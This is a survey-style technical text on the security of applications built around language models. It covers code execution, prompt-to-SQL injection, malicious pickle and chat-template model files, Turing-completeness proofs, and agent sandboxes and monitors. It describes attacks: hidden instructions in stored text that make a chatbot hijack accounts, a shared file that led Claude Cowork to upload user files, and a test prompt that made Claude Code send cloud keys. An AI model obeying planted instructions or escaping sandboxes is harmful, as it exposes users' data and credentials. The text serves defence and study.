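| Result | Applications |
|---|---|
| An attacker could run code on the server | 16 |
| An attacker could misuse the database only | 1 |
| The application failed during the test | 13 |
| The application apparently couldn't run code | 10 |
| The application restricted what users could ask | 3 |
| The application ran the code behind a protective barrier | 2 |
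| Unknown reason for failure | 6 |

In 14 of the 16 applications, the researchers could take lasting control of the server, and in four they could become its administrator. An attacker with this control can steal the passwords and access keys stored on the server or change the answers other visitors receive.

The result doesn't mean that a third of all such applications were vulnerable, because Liu and colleagues chose ones that used known dangerous functions or advertised similar features. Some were also experiments that barely worked. The attack succeeded on 14 of the 24 applications whose source code they could read, but only three of the other 27. About 20 applications appeared to run generated code, and 16 of those let an attacker run their own code, which may be a fairer measure of how badly the common design failed.

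Some developers had tried to contain the code. PandasAI, a tool for analysing tables, ran it in a Python sandbox that blocked certain words and functions. Liu and colleagues escaped the sandbox by following links between Python's own objects, a weakness much like the one that had led Stinner to abandon pysandbox ten years earlier. After LlamaIndex's developers fixed its flaw, Liu and colleagues bypassed the fix through an outside library. Auto-GPT, the one framework in which they found no exploitable flaw, ran each program in a Docker container. Other researchers had previously escaped that container by overwriting its configuration file.

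The two applications with a barrier ran the generated Python in the visitor's own browser, using a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly. A visitor who tricks the model then attacks only their own browser tab. The drawbacks are a slow first visit and fewer libraries. The protection is weaker against indirect prompt injection, because a visitor who opens a stranger's file may end up running the attacker's code in their own browser, where it can access whatever the page can reach.

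### Questions that become SQL

Frameworks could also turn a visitor's question into a database query. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues studied this feature of LangChain in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), using a job website they built for testing. When a visitor asked for, say, the five best-paid jobs in London, LangChain sent the model the question and a description of the database. The model wrote an SQL query, LangChain ran it, and the model turned the results into a sentence.

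The chatbot's database account could read and change everything. With LangChain's standard prompt, a visitor who knew no SQL could delete the table of users or change another person's telephone number by asking in plain English. Parameterised queries don't help, because the model writes the whole query, as the shop's analyst did.

Pedro and colleagues then added rules to the prompt. Under a rule that the model should only read data, it refused a simple request to delete a table, but complied when the request included an invented record of the same command succeeding earlier. Another rule was that the model should show visitors only their own records, and a visitor got around it by claiming to be someone else.

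They also hid instructions in a job description. When another visitor asked about current vacancies, the chatbot read the description and answered that there were none. In a more elaborate attack, the chatbot changed a user's email address, which would let the attacker take over the account, and then answered the visitor's question normally. This second attack worked only on chatbots that could run several queries in a row.

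They ran each attack 30 times with GPT-3.5. Every attack worked every time on at least one type of chatbot, and the lowest success rate was 60%. They also tried seven models from different developers, and all those that could run such a chatbot reliably were vulnerable to most of the attacks. GPT-4 was the most resistant and withstood the attack on the email address. Much newer models may resist these particular texts, but testing cannot prove that a prompt will withstand every other attack.

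Four defences together stopped all the attacks in the study:

| Defence | What it prevented | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the chatbot an account that can only read | Deleting or changing records | Reading other people's records |
| Rewriting each query so that it sees only the visitor's own rows | Reading other people's records | Any sensitive table the developer forgets to list |
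| Putting the visitor's own data in the prompt beforehand | Reading other people's records | Cases with too much data for the prompt |
| Asking a second model to check the query's results | Following instructions hidden in stored text | Text that fools the second model as well |

The first two are the most dependable, because they work even if the attacker controls every word the model writes. Rewriting added less than 0.002 seconds per query, while the second model added about 0.4 seconds. But the rewriting program used its own SQL parser, which might interpret a query differently from the database's parser. PostgreSQL, the database in the study, can also restrict access to individual rows itself. This would avoid the need for a second parser, but the application would have to securely identify the visitor to the database.

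The applications in both studies made the mistake of running generated text with their own permissions. The website's server could read secret keys and the chatbot's account could delete tables, so anyone who could influence the model's output could do the same. The generated code and queries needed only the permissions of the visitor who asked the question.

Developers have kept making related mistakes. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* collects 116 flaws in systems built around language models and in their supporting software. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) examines classic web vulnerabilities in such systems, using a test application released for others to study.

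### Model files as programs

An attacker could exploit two of the flaws that Liu and colleagues list without conversing with a model, by getting an application to load a file the attacker had prepared. One of these files was supposed to contain only a saved prompt. Developers who download models from strangers face the same danger, because several common model file formats can contain code.

A trained model consists mostly of very large tables of numbers, called weights. For years, developers usually saved them with pickle, Python's standard way of storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine that rebuilds the objects. Some instructions supply numbers and text, some assemble them into lists, and some call Python functions by name. Recreating complicated objects requires these calls, but a pickle file can also use them to delete files or start programs.

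Pickle's instructions include no loops, but a pickle file can call a function that runs any Python program supplied as text. That program runs with the permissions of whoever loads the model. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) compares a harmless model file with a copy that has a few extra instructions at the front, which would delete the developer's files on loading. According to the study, attackers can also insert code into files saved by several other methods, including joblib, dill and HDF5.

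Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, introduced a restricted format called safetensors in 2022. A file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists the name, shape and position of each table of numbers. The numbers come after it. The format has no way to name a function, so loading a file can't call one. A program can check that every table fits inside the file before using any of them, as language-theoretic security recommends.

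Safetensors has not replaced pickle. *PickleBall* (2025) tracked popular models on Hugging Face and found that pickle files were still common and that their monthly downloads were increasing. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle copy for older software. The download figures group models by the formats in their repositories, or shared folders, so they don't show which copy people loaded when both were available.

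*DITTO* (2026) counted 10,125 files that might use pickle in recently created, popular repositories. Hugging Face's own scanner had results for 8,859 of them, with 5,840 labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The search covered only file types that can contain pickle, so these numbers don't give pickle's share of all models. They show that publishers were still uploading thousands of pickle files, and that the scanner couldn't clear about a third of those it had checked. A file labelled "caution" may be harmless, and the scanner may label a malicious file "safe" because a function that looks harmless can call another that isn't.

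In January 2025, PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, began loading pickle files by default with a restricted reader that permits only a short list of functions. Most existing files still work, and developers can turn the restriction off for a file that needs other functions.

Safetensors protects only the weights. A model with an unusual design may come with its own Python code, which the user has to run to use the model. Many models also come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the messages of a conversation into the single text the model expects. Templates use Jinja, a language with loops and conditions that was created for building web pages. In 2024, researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a popular library for running models on personal computers, ran these templates without a sandbox, so a downloaded model could take over the user's account. The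 maintainers added a sandbox, but a hostile template can still do damage inside it, because it writes the final prompt and can add an instruction that neither the developer nor the user sees.

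## How much language models and agents can compute, 2019–2026

A prompt may be a kind of program, like a pickle file or a chat template, because a model acts on the text it receives. If a prompt could make a model carry out any computation, no general method could predict what the model would do with a stranger's text. Researchers have published proofs both that language models are Turing-complete and that they aren't. The proofs differ mainly in their assumptions about what can grow as the task gets longer.

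Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the numbers at every position by mixing in numbers from earlier positions. Each earlier position gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. After the last layer, the transformer uses the numbers at the final position to score every possible next token.

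A real transformer has a fixed number of layers, a fixed precision (the number of digits it keeps for each number) and a fixed context window (the most tokens it can process at once). It can still carry out long calculations by generating intermediate steps, which become part of its input. Researchers call this chain of thought.

### Proofs that transformers are universal

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, gave the first proof for transformers. For any Turing machine, they construct a transformer that produces one output for each step of the machine. Each output records the machine's state and the symbol it is scanning. The transformer works out the next output in three stages:

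1. It looks up the machine's rule, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.
2. It adds up all the moves so far to find which square the machine will scan next.
3. It uses attention to find the last step at which the machine was on that square, and copies the symbol written then.

The transformer's earlier outputs record everything the machine wrote, so it doesn't need a tape. The network is small, with one layer to process the input and three to produce the output.

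The proof relies on assumptions that no real model meets. The transformer stores numbers with unlimited digits, which it needs to tell positions apart in a run of any length. Pérez and colleagues pointed out that it is no longer Turing-complete if the number of digits is fixed. The transformer can also look back at every earlier output, and it uses hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, while real models use softmax, which gives every position some weight.

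Later proofs relaxed some of these assumptions. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) describes a single transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. Its weights stay fixed, and the prompt serves as the program. The paper acknowledges that real models have limited context windows and use softmax, and that training might never produce such a transformer.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the number of bits in the model fixed and lets the window grow with the memory the task needs. Earlier proofs had suggested that the window must grow with the number of steps, which can be far larger. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025), Jiang, Hahn and colleagues replaced hard attention with softmax. Softmax makes it difficult to find one exact position on a tape but works well for counting, so they simulated a Turing-complete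 machine whose memory consists of a few counters.

### A fixed model with an external memory

These proofs construct special transformers on paper. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, instead connected an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory without changing the model's weights. The combination simulated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols.

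The memory held the tape, the machine's position on it, and a prompt for each of the 15 states. In state A, for example, the machine writes 0, moves right and goes to state B if it scans a 0. If it scans a 1, it writes 1, moves right and stays in A. One step of the simulation works like this:

1. Ordinary software fetches the prompt for state A and inserts the symbol at the current position.
2. The model reads the prompt, which contains both possible results and the condition for choosing between them, and outputs the result that applies.
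3. The software picks out the changes by simple pattern matching and saves the new symbol, position and state to the memory.

The model therefore only had to evaluate one condition at a time. One state does the same thing whichever symbol it scans, which left 29 cases. Schuurmans ran all 29 with the model's random sampling turned off, and the model gave the right output each time. This proved that the whole simulation worked, provided the memory could grow without limit.

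Some other models failed, and he found this one brittle. He couldn't get it to handle "if, then, else" reliably, so he rewrote every condition without the "else".

A table with 30 entries could have replaced the model. The universality comes from the loop and the unlimited memory, much as a Turing machine's power comes from combining a small table of rules with an unlimited tape. Schuurmans notes that a model with a limited context window is equivalent to a finite automaton, which can recognise only regular languages. His design stores prompts and data in the same memory, so anyone who could write to that memory could change the program.

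Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, conceded that the pattern-matching software had weakened this result because it did some of the computation. They removed both the software and the external memory. With a single prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied 2,027 rules that are enough to simulate the same universal machine. The model processed a window at the start of a long sequence of symbols and added its output to the end, and the window then moved forward by one symbol. The sequence outside the window served as the tape.

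### How software manages the context

Small details of such an arrangement can change what the system can compute. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, compare several ways of handling text that doesn't fit in the window. If the model adds one token to the end for each token that leaves the start, the sequence never gets longer than the original input, which limits the system's memory to that length. If it can add two tokens at a time, the sequence can grow, and the system can be Turing-complete.

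Coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can replace earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary written by the model. Cui and colleagues prove that a system that relies only on such summaries can recognise only regular languages. For example, it can't check whether two passages of arbitrary length are identical, because it has to discard part of the first before it has read all of the second. But coding assistants can also save files and run commands. Cui and colleagues point out that a system that can run Python programs is Turing-complete whatever model it uses.

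Cui and colleagues also object to how researchers describe the earlier proofs. A system is Turing-complete in the usual sense only if a single version of it works on inputs of every length. Many of the proofs use a larger window or more digits for longer tasks, which they count as using a different transformer. They compare this to electronic circuits, since engineers can build a circuit that adds numbers of any given length but need a larger one for longer numbers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) similarly restates earlier results as being about transformers that simulate a Turing machine within a given limit on time and memory.

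### What one transformer can't do

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask what a single fixed transformer can do with inputs of unlimited length. The transformer can write out any working first, and only its final answer has to be correct. They prove that a transformer with finite precision can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length, so it isn't Turing-complete.

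Consider the sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on. Every extra "+1" changes the answer, so the transformer must respond differently to every length. Qiao and colleagues assume that it keeps *q* decimal places and treats any number above 10<sup>*q*</sup> as infinite. This causes two problems in very long sums:

- The transformer identifies positions by the sines and cosines of certain angles. With limited digits, these values start to repeat after some number of positions.
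- Attention divides each position's score by the total. Once more than 10<sup>2*q*</sup> positions have the same positive score, the total counts as infinite, and every weight becomes zero.

As a result, two long sums that differ by the right number of copies of "+1" produce identical numbers at the final position in every layer. The transformer therefore outputs the same answer to both, token by token, and at least one answer is wrong.

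Even with three decimal places, this argument needs more than a million repetitions. It also doesn't apply directly to real processors, which round numbers differently.

Qiao and colleagues then consider a transformer with unlimited precision. They prove a limit on how much the scores for the next token can change when somebody changes one token of the input, other than the last. For a transformer with *L* layers and an input of *n* tokens, the change is at most

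*C* · (ln *n*)<sup>*L*−1</sup> / *n*

where *C* is a constant that depends only on the transformer. For three layers and 1,000 tokens, ln *n* is about 6.91, its square is about 47.7, and the limit is about 0.048*C*. For 1,000,000 tokens, the square is about 191 and the limit is about 0.00019*C*. An input 1,000 times longer makes the limit 250 times smaller.

One token's influence shrinks because it shares attention with all the others, and its weight is at most roughly proportional to 1/*n*. In later layers, the changed token also acts through the positions it has already affected, which adds a factor of ln *n* per layer. Qiao and colleagues construct transformers that come close to the limit, which shows that only the constant in the formula can be improved.

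Changing one digit in a long arithmetic expression can change the answer but barely changes the scores a transformer gives to possible next tokens. If the chosen token must always beat the runner-up by some fixed margin, the transformer will give the same answer to two expressions that need different ones once the expressions are long enough. Qiao and colleagues conclude that such a transformer can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with unlimited precision.

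Without the fixed margin, they prove only that training has zero probability of producing a transformer that always succeeds. The proof assumes that training doesn't favour particular exact values of the weights, and that the number of acceptable ways to write out the working grows somewhat more slowly than the square root of the input's length. They leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be Turing-complete without these assumptions.

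The formula has little to do with the inputs real models receive. Llama 3.1-8B, which Qiao and colleagues use in their experiments, has 32 layers. With *L* = 32, the limit rises until the input reaches about 29 trillion tokens and then falls. The formula therefore doesn't show that a short hostile sentence in a long document has little effect, and it offers no protection against prompt injection. Even a tiny change in the scores can also change the output if two tokens are nearly tied.

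### Why an agent can do more

Qiao and colleagues prove that an agent can be Turing-complete even if its transformers have finite precision. Their agent has a memory, one transformer that makes decisions, another that carries out steps, and a few simple tools. It works in a loop:

1. The memory starts with the input.
2. The decision transformer reads the memory, and a tool checks whether its output means that the work is finished.
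3. If not, another tool passes the relevant text to the second transformer, which carries out one step.
4. A tool writes the result to the memory, and the loop starts again.

Each pass simulates one step of a Turing machine, so a calculation of 1,000 steps takes at most 1,001 passes. The tools don't depend on which machine the agent simulates, and one transformer with suitable prompts can do both jobs. The precision it needs depends on how many states the machine has and doesn't increase with the length of the input. As in Schuurmans's system, the memory has to be unlimited. The decision transformer receives the whole memory on each pass, so a practical version would need a tool that fetches only the relevant part.

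To test the idea, Qiao and colleagues gave three models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In one version, the model could write out its working but had to answer in a single response. In the other, an agent solved the expression one operation at a time. Given 2+2×4+3, the model first chose the multiplication sign. Software that did no arithmetic itself then fetched 2×4, the model calculated 8, and the software changed the stored expression to 2+8+3.

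At 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points with Llama 3.1-8B, 18 with Qwen3-8B and 35 with GLM4.5-air. The researchers give a full breakdown for GLM4.5-air:

| | Single response | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.92% | 83.38% |
| Mistakes in mathematics | 341 | 126 |
| Output cut off or in the wrong format | 11 | 90 |

The agent made far fewer mathematical mistakes but many more formatting mistakes, because each extra request to the model was another chance to break the format. On short expressions, it sometimes did only as well as the single response, or worse. The proofs assume that the transformer never makes a mistake, but if each pass succeeded 99% of the time, 30 passes would all succeed only about 74% of the time.

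Breaking up long calculations helped these models in the experiment, but that result can't confirm the theorems, which concern inputs of unlimited length. Some of the improvement may come from extra computation, because the agent could make many requests to the model and the single version could make only one.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The proofs are compatible because they concern different systems:

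| | What can grow without limit? | Is the system Turing-complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Window and precision | Yes |
| *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* | Window, chosen to fit the task | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | Window, precision and the scale of attention scores | Yes |
| Schuurmans | External memory | Yes |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | The sequence outside the window | Yes |
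| Cui and colleagues, with summaries only | Only the input | No |
| Qiao and colleagues, one transformer with finite precision | Input and written working | No |
| Qiao and colleagues, agent | Memory | Yes |

The results on softmax, which appear to conflict most directly, rest on different assumptions about attention. Qiao and colleagues assume that attention scores stay within fixed limits. Jiang and colleagues multiply the scores by ln *n*, so the scores can grow with the input. Suppose one token among 1,000 has a score of 2 and the others have 0. Ordinary softmax gives that token about 0.7% of the weight, but multiplying the scores by ln 1,000 first raises its share to about 99.9%. A transformer that scales its scores this way can keep focusing on one token however long the input becomes.

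The stricter definition that Cui and Qiao use is closer to how companies deploy models, since a company normally runs the same model on short and long inputs. But real agents, like all physical computers, have finite memory, so strictly speaking none of them is Turing-complete.

A model's own computational power matters less for security than what the software around it can do. For example, a transformer can output a tool call that forwards a company's email even if it can't add a very long list of numbers.

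### Is an agent's behaviour undecidable?

In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that predicting whether an agent will take a particular sensitive action is "mathematically equivalent to the Halting Problem". They conclude that fixed permissions can't adequately control agents.

The proof adapts the argument about a program that leaks an address book. It replaces the program with an agent prompted to ignore outside instructions, simulate a Turing machine, and delete everything on the computer if and only if the simulation halts.

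The proof covers all possible agents and assumes that they have unlimited time and memory and follow their prompts perfectly. A company usually wants to know about one agent, which might have a fixed amount of memory and stop after 50 tool calls. Such an agent always finishes. The company can test what it does with a known email by running it on a copy of the mailbox, although the live agent may behave differently if it makes random choices or reads a web page that has changed.

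Finding out what the agent would do with every possible email is much harder. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>500</sup> possible emails of 100 tokens. A checker could in principle try them all, because the number is finite, but no computer could finish. Tests can cover only a tiny sample, and an attacker can look for an email that the tests missed. Shi and colleagues are therefore right that nobody can check every agent in advance, and an exhaustive check is impractical even for one limited agent.

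The limit on steps may also not stop a long calculation, because an agent that saves notes can read them and continue the next time it runs. The operator then has to limit the total number of steps across all runs.

The conclusion about permissions doesn't follow from the proof, which is about whether an agent will attempt a deletion. A reference monitor of the kind Schneider described can block the deletion without predicting it. An operator can also give the agent only tools that can't delete anything, and can confirm this by examining the tools without studying the model.

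Shi and colleagues extend their argument to permission checks that take context into account. An agent may list the files in a folder, which is harmless, and later delete them. A check on the listing can't predict the deletion without simulating everything the agent will do in between. But the monitor doesn't need that prediction, because it can allow the listing and still refuse the deletion.

They also use Rice's theorem to argue that no filter can detect every prompt injection. The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, so it doesn't settle the question for one model with a limited context window. The more immediate difficulty is that detecting an injection depends on what the user intended, which nobody has defined precisely.

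In their strongest example, an agent with permission to read email might use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. A rule that only allows or forbids reading can't separate these uses, even if the agent is certain to finish, so the problem doesn't depend on undecidability. A monitor could stop the agent from sending anything after it has opened a password-reset email, but somebody has to think of that rule, and the monitor has to recognise such emails.

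## Agents that write and run code, 2024–2026

The arithmetic agent in Qiao and colleagues' experiment called one operation at a time. Since 2024, developers have increasingly given agents an interpreter instead, so that the model can write a whole program for it to run. This saves many requests to the model, but the user, like the operator of a time-sharing computer, now has to work out how to run a program that nobody has read.

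### Code as the form of action

Suppose Alice asks an agent which of her 40 suppliers charges the least in pounds. With separate tool calls, the agent makes one call to look up the first supplier's price, waits for the result, makes another to convert it to pounds, and repeats both steps for the other 39 suppliers, making 80 calls in all. If it can write Python, it writes a short loop that does all the look-ups and conversions and prints the cheapest supplier.

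In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 17 models. Each model had to act by writing Python, JSON, or text in a fixed format. When a task needed only one tool call, Python was the best format for 8 of the 17, so a model's familiarity with code didn't help much on its own.

The researchers then wrote 82 harder tasks, such as planning a trip, that usually needed several tools, and allowed at most ten turns for each. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns on average with Python.

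Python scored highest or tied for highest with 12 of the 17 models, though one of those 12 failed every task in all three formats. Six of the eight models with public weights solved fewer than 5% of the tasks in every format, so a difference of one or two tasks could decide which format came first for them. All 17 models are now long out of date, and later models are much better at programming than any of them, so the GPT-4 result is the most informative.

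Wang and colleagues give several reasons for the gain. Models learn from enormous amounts of published code but few examples of tool calls. A program can store a result and reuse it, repeat a step, or choose between steps. It can also use existing Python packages, and if it fails, the error message helps the model correct it.

### The Model Context Protocol

A program that compares prices still needs access to the suppliers' price lists. Developers used to write a separate connection for each pair of agent and service, so 10 agents and 20 services could need 200 connections. In November 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these connections. With a shared standard, the same 10 agents and 20 services need only 30 pieces of software, one for each.

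The service's piece is called an MCP server. In the original arrangement:

1. The agent's software connects to the server and logs in for the user.
2. The server sends a list of its tools, with a description of what each does and what inputs it needs.
3. The software adds the whole list to the model's context.
4. When the model outputs a tool call, the software passes it to the server and adds the reply to the context.

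*Code Mode*, an article by Varda and Pai of the internet company Cloudflare, points out that an agent can use an MCP server even if the agent's developer and the server's developer have never heard of each other. People soon built thousands of servers, and some agents had hundreds of tools.

The lists of tools then began to fill the context window. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that tool definitions and results can take up more than 50,000 tokens before the agent reads the user's request. Results also pass through the model between tools. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of copying the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from Google Drive into a customer record. The model reads the transcript and then has to rewrite all of it in the next tool call, which can add 50,000 tokens and lead to copying mistakes.

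### Tools as functions

Cloudflare and Anthropic published similar methods for connecting models to tools in September and November 2025, respectively. Software turns every tool into a function in a programming language, and the model writes a program that calls the functions it needs. The program can pass data, such as a transcript, directly from one function to another. Cloudflare's Varda and Pai compare the older method, in which the model calls tools directly, to giving Shakespeare a month of Mandarin lessons and then asking him to write a play in it.

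Varda and Pai didn't say how many tokens this saved, but others have:

| | Tokens with tool calls | Tokens with code | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's worked example | 150,000 | 2,000 | 98.7% |
| Cloudflare's entire programming interface | 1.17 million | About 1,000 | 99.9% |
| AIMultiple's test | 775,000 | 175,000 | 77.4% |

Anthropic's figure comes from a single example, in which the model reads only the tool definitions it needs. Cloudflare's comes from Carey's later article, in *Code Mode*, about a server that covers more than 2,500 operations with two tools, one to search for an operation and one to run code. The article compares it with a server that listed every operation separately. Nobody could have used that server, because the list would not have fitted in the context window of the leading models.

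AIMultiple's *Code execution with MCP*, from a commercial research site, reports a direct comparison in which the model wrote 2.2 times as many tokens when it used code. Companies usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for those it reads, but even if written tokens cost five times as much, using code would still cut the cost by about 73%. The benefit should be much smaller for an agent with only two or three tools, and mbgsec's *Code execution with MCP* (2025), a security blogger's comment on Anthropic's article, questions whether the method suits such agents at all.

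In March 2026, Cloudflare announced that code mode was on by default for all MCP server portals, the gateways through which a company's agents reach several MCP servers (*Code mode for MCP server portals*, 2026). Some programmers skip MCP altogether. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, writes that he no longer uses it with coding agents because ordinary command-line programs and libraries do the same job. Carey objects that this requires giving the agent a command line, which exposes far more of the system to attack.

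Code can also keep private data away from the model. For example, a program can copy customers' email addresses from a spreadsheet into a sales database without showing them to the model. Anthropic describes software that replaces each address with a placeholder wherever the model would see it, then restores the real address when the program sends it to the database. Because the model can't follow instructions it never reads, keeping data away from it also removes some opportunities for prompt injection.

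### What a reviewer loses

When an agent makes separate tool calls, such as "read letter 14" or "send the translation to the accountant", Alice can look at each one before it runs. If the agent writes a program instead, the program may choose recipients in a loop, from data it hasn't fetched yet. Alice then can't tell from reading the program who will receive mail, and by approving it she may be approving a thousand messages. By Rice's theorem, no checker can determine the recipients for every program.

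A monitor can still check each message as the program tries to send it. In Cloudflare's design, the agent's own software passes every function call to the service and can refuse any address that isn't on Alice's list. But neither Alice nor the model sees what happens between the calls. A model that handled the letters one at a time might have stopped when the fifth looked wrong, but a loop continues unless its author included a check.

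The list of tools also becomes less informative. An administrator who sees that an agent has tools called "search" and "execute" learns almost nothing about what it can do, since "execute" covers everything from reading statistics to changing a firewall. Carey explains that users choose permissions when they connect the agent, and that its access token grants only those permissions. An administrator therefore has to inspect the token to find out what the agent can do.

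mbgsec asks why generated code should run immediately at all. A person could review a new program first, and the agent could then reuse it freely within set limits. This would suit a report that Alice needs every month, but reviewing a program that will run only once could take longer than doing the task by hand. Nordic APIs' *How Code Mode Builds on MCP for Agent Tooling* adds that developers may have to debug code they didn't write, and that companies with strict compliance rules may still need audits or manual reviews.

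Anthropic acknowledges that generated code needs a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, all of which cost effort that direct tool calls avoid.

### Sandboxes for generated code

Cloudflare runs each generated program in an isolate, a separate environment within V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. An isolate starts in a few milliseconds and needs only a few megabytes of memory, so Cloudflare can create one for each program and discard it afterwards. The program has no internet access. It receives objects that represent the connected services and can call only the functions those objects offer. Software outside the isolate holds the access keys and adds them to each request.

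These objects are capabilities of the kind Dennis and Van Horn proposed. Varda and Pai conclude that generated code can't leak the keys, which is true because the keys never enter the isolate. The code can still leak other data through any connected service that sends messages. The barrier also depends heavily on the absence of exploitable flaws in V8, a large and complicated program.

A coding agent needs much more than a few functions. It edits files, installs packages and runs tests, often through the command line of the programmer's own computer. Claude Code and Codex both limit these commands using features of the operating system, and the limits also cover any other programs that the commands start. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describe the usual settings, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, an agent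 for general office work that originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine:

| | Where can commands write? | What can they read? | What can they reach on the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with its sandbox on | The project folder | Most of the computer, except blocked folders | Approved domains, and new ones if the user agrees |
| Codex on the user's computer | The project folder and temporary folders | Files that no rule blocks | Nothing, unless the user allows it |
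| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | An isolated container | The contents of the container | Nothing, unless the user allows it |
| Claude Cowork | Folders the user has shared for writing | Folders the user has shared | Approved domains |

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why an agent needs limits on both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's private keys, and one that could change any file could alter the system to give itself network access.

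Some files inside the project need protection too. Git, the program that most developers use to record versions of their code, can run programs called hooks at certain moments, such as when somebody saves a new version. If an agent could write a hook, Git could run it outside the sandbox, with the programmer's permissions, when the programmer used Git. The Concept virus had used Word's default template in much the same way. Codex makes Git's folder read-only, and Zed, a code editor, doesn't let its agent even request permission to write there.

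Coding agents can also be attacked at start-up. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could name a program to run. A stranger's project could therefore run code as soon as the user opened it, much as Word documents once ran macros. Anthropic received three reports of flaws of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026, and changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer.

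### Where the keys are kept

An agent that can read most of a disk can also read any passwords and access keys stored there. OpenAI lets users block Codex from reading files that contain them. In its cloud, OpenAI runs each Codex task in two phases. The first phase installs the project's packages, with internet access and any secrets the installation needs. OpenAI then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off internet access before the agent starts.

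Claude Code's cloud version never puts the user's real Git password in the sandbox. To publish changes, the agent sends them to a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks that they are going to the permitted branch of the project and then attaches the real password. For other hosted agents, Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* describes a vault that supplies the right login token for each connection.

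In an internal test at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded a colleague to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions but also told it to send the colleague's cloud access keys to an outside address. Claude Code sent the keys in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic points out that software designed to detect suspicious instructions had nothing to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Blocking access to the keys or to the outside address would have prevented every transfer.

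### Fewer questions for the user

Claude Code originally asked for permission before changing a file or running most commands. Users approved about 93% of these permission prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. In Anthropic's own use, running commands in a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, since commands that stay within the sandbox's limits need no approval. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that sandboxed agents in the code editor Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. By February 2026, a third of Cursor requests on supported systems ran in its sandbox.

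These figures measure interruptions, not prevented attacks. Fewer interruptions probably help security indirectly, because a person who sees one request an hour is more likely to read it than a person who sees thirty.

Both companies also offer a second model to judge the remaining requests. OpenAI's reviewer checks only actions that would leave the sandbox or otherwise need approval, and if the review fails or times out, the action doesn't go ahead. Anthropic's equivalent wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic says it shouldn't replace a sandbox.

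The developers list several gaps in the sandboxes. Claude Code's sandbox covers commands but not the built-in tools for editing files or controlling the screen, which have their own permission rules. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, it would refuse to run them, and administrators can configure it to do so.

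Cowork's users are often not programmers, so Anthropic doesn't expect them to judge commands and relies more on the virtual machine. But the agent became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside and left only code execution inside. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

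### What an approved service can do

An allowlist restricts which domains a program can contact, but a single domain can offer many different functions. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own servers because Cowork needs them to work. Someone outside the company showed that a malicious file in a shared folder could carry hidden instructions and an access key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the address was on the allowlist.

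Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because approving a domain makes every function there available to whatever runs in the sandbox. It fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the login token issued for the user's own session. The agent can still contact Anthropic, but only on behalf of that user's account. Hardy's solution for the compiler similarly tied write permission to one particular file.

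An approved service can also pass data on to others. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that AIR, a start-up that sells AI security, found that an approved server could relay data from Vercel's widely used sandbox to a server the sandbox had never contacted. AIR had seen no sign that anyone had used the flaw, and told Smalley that Vercel needed time to fix it.

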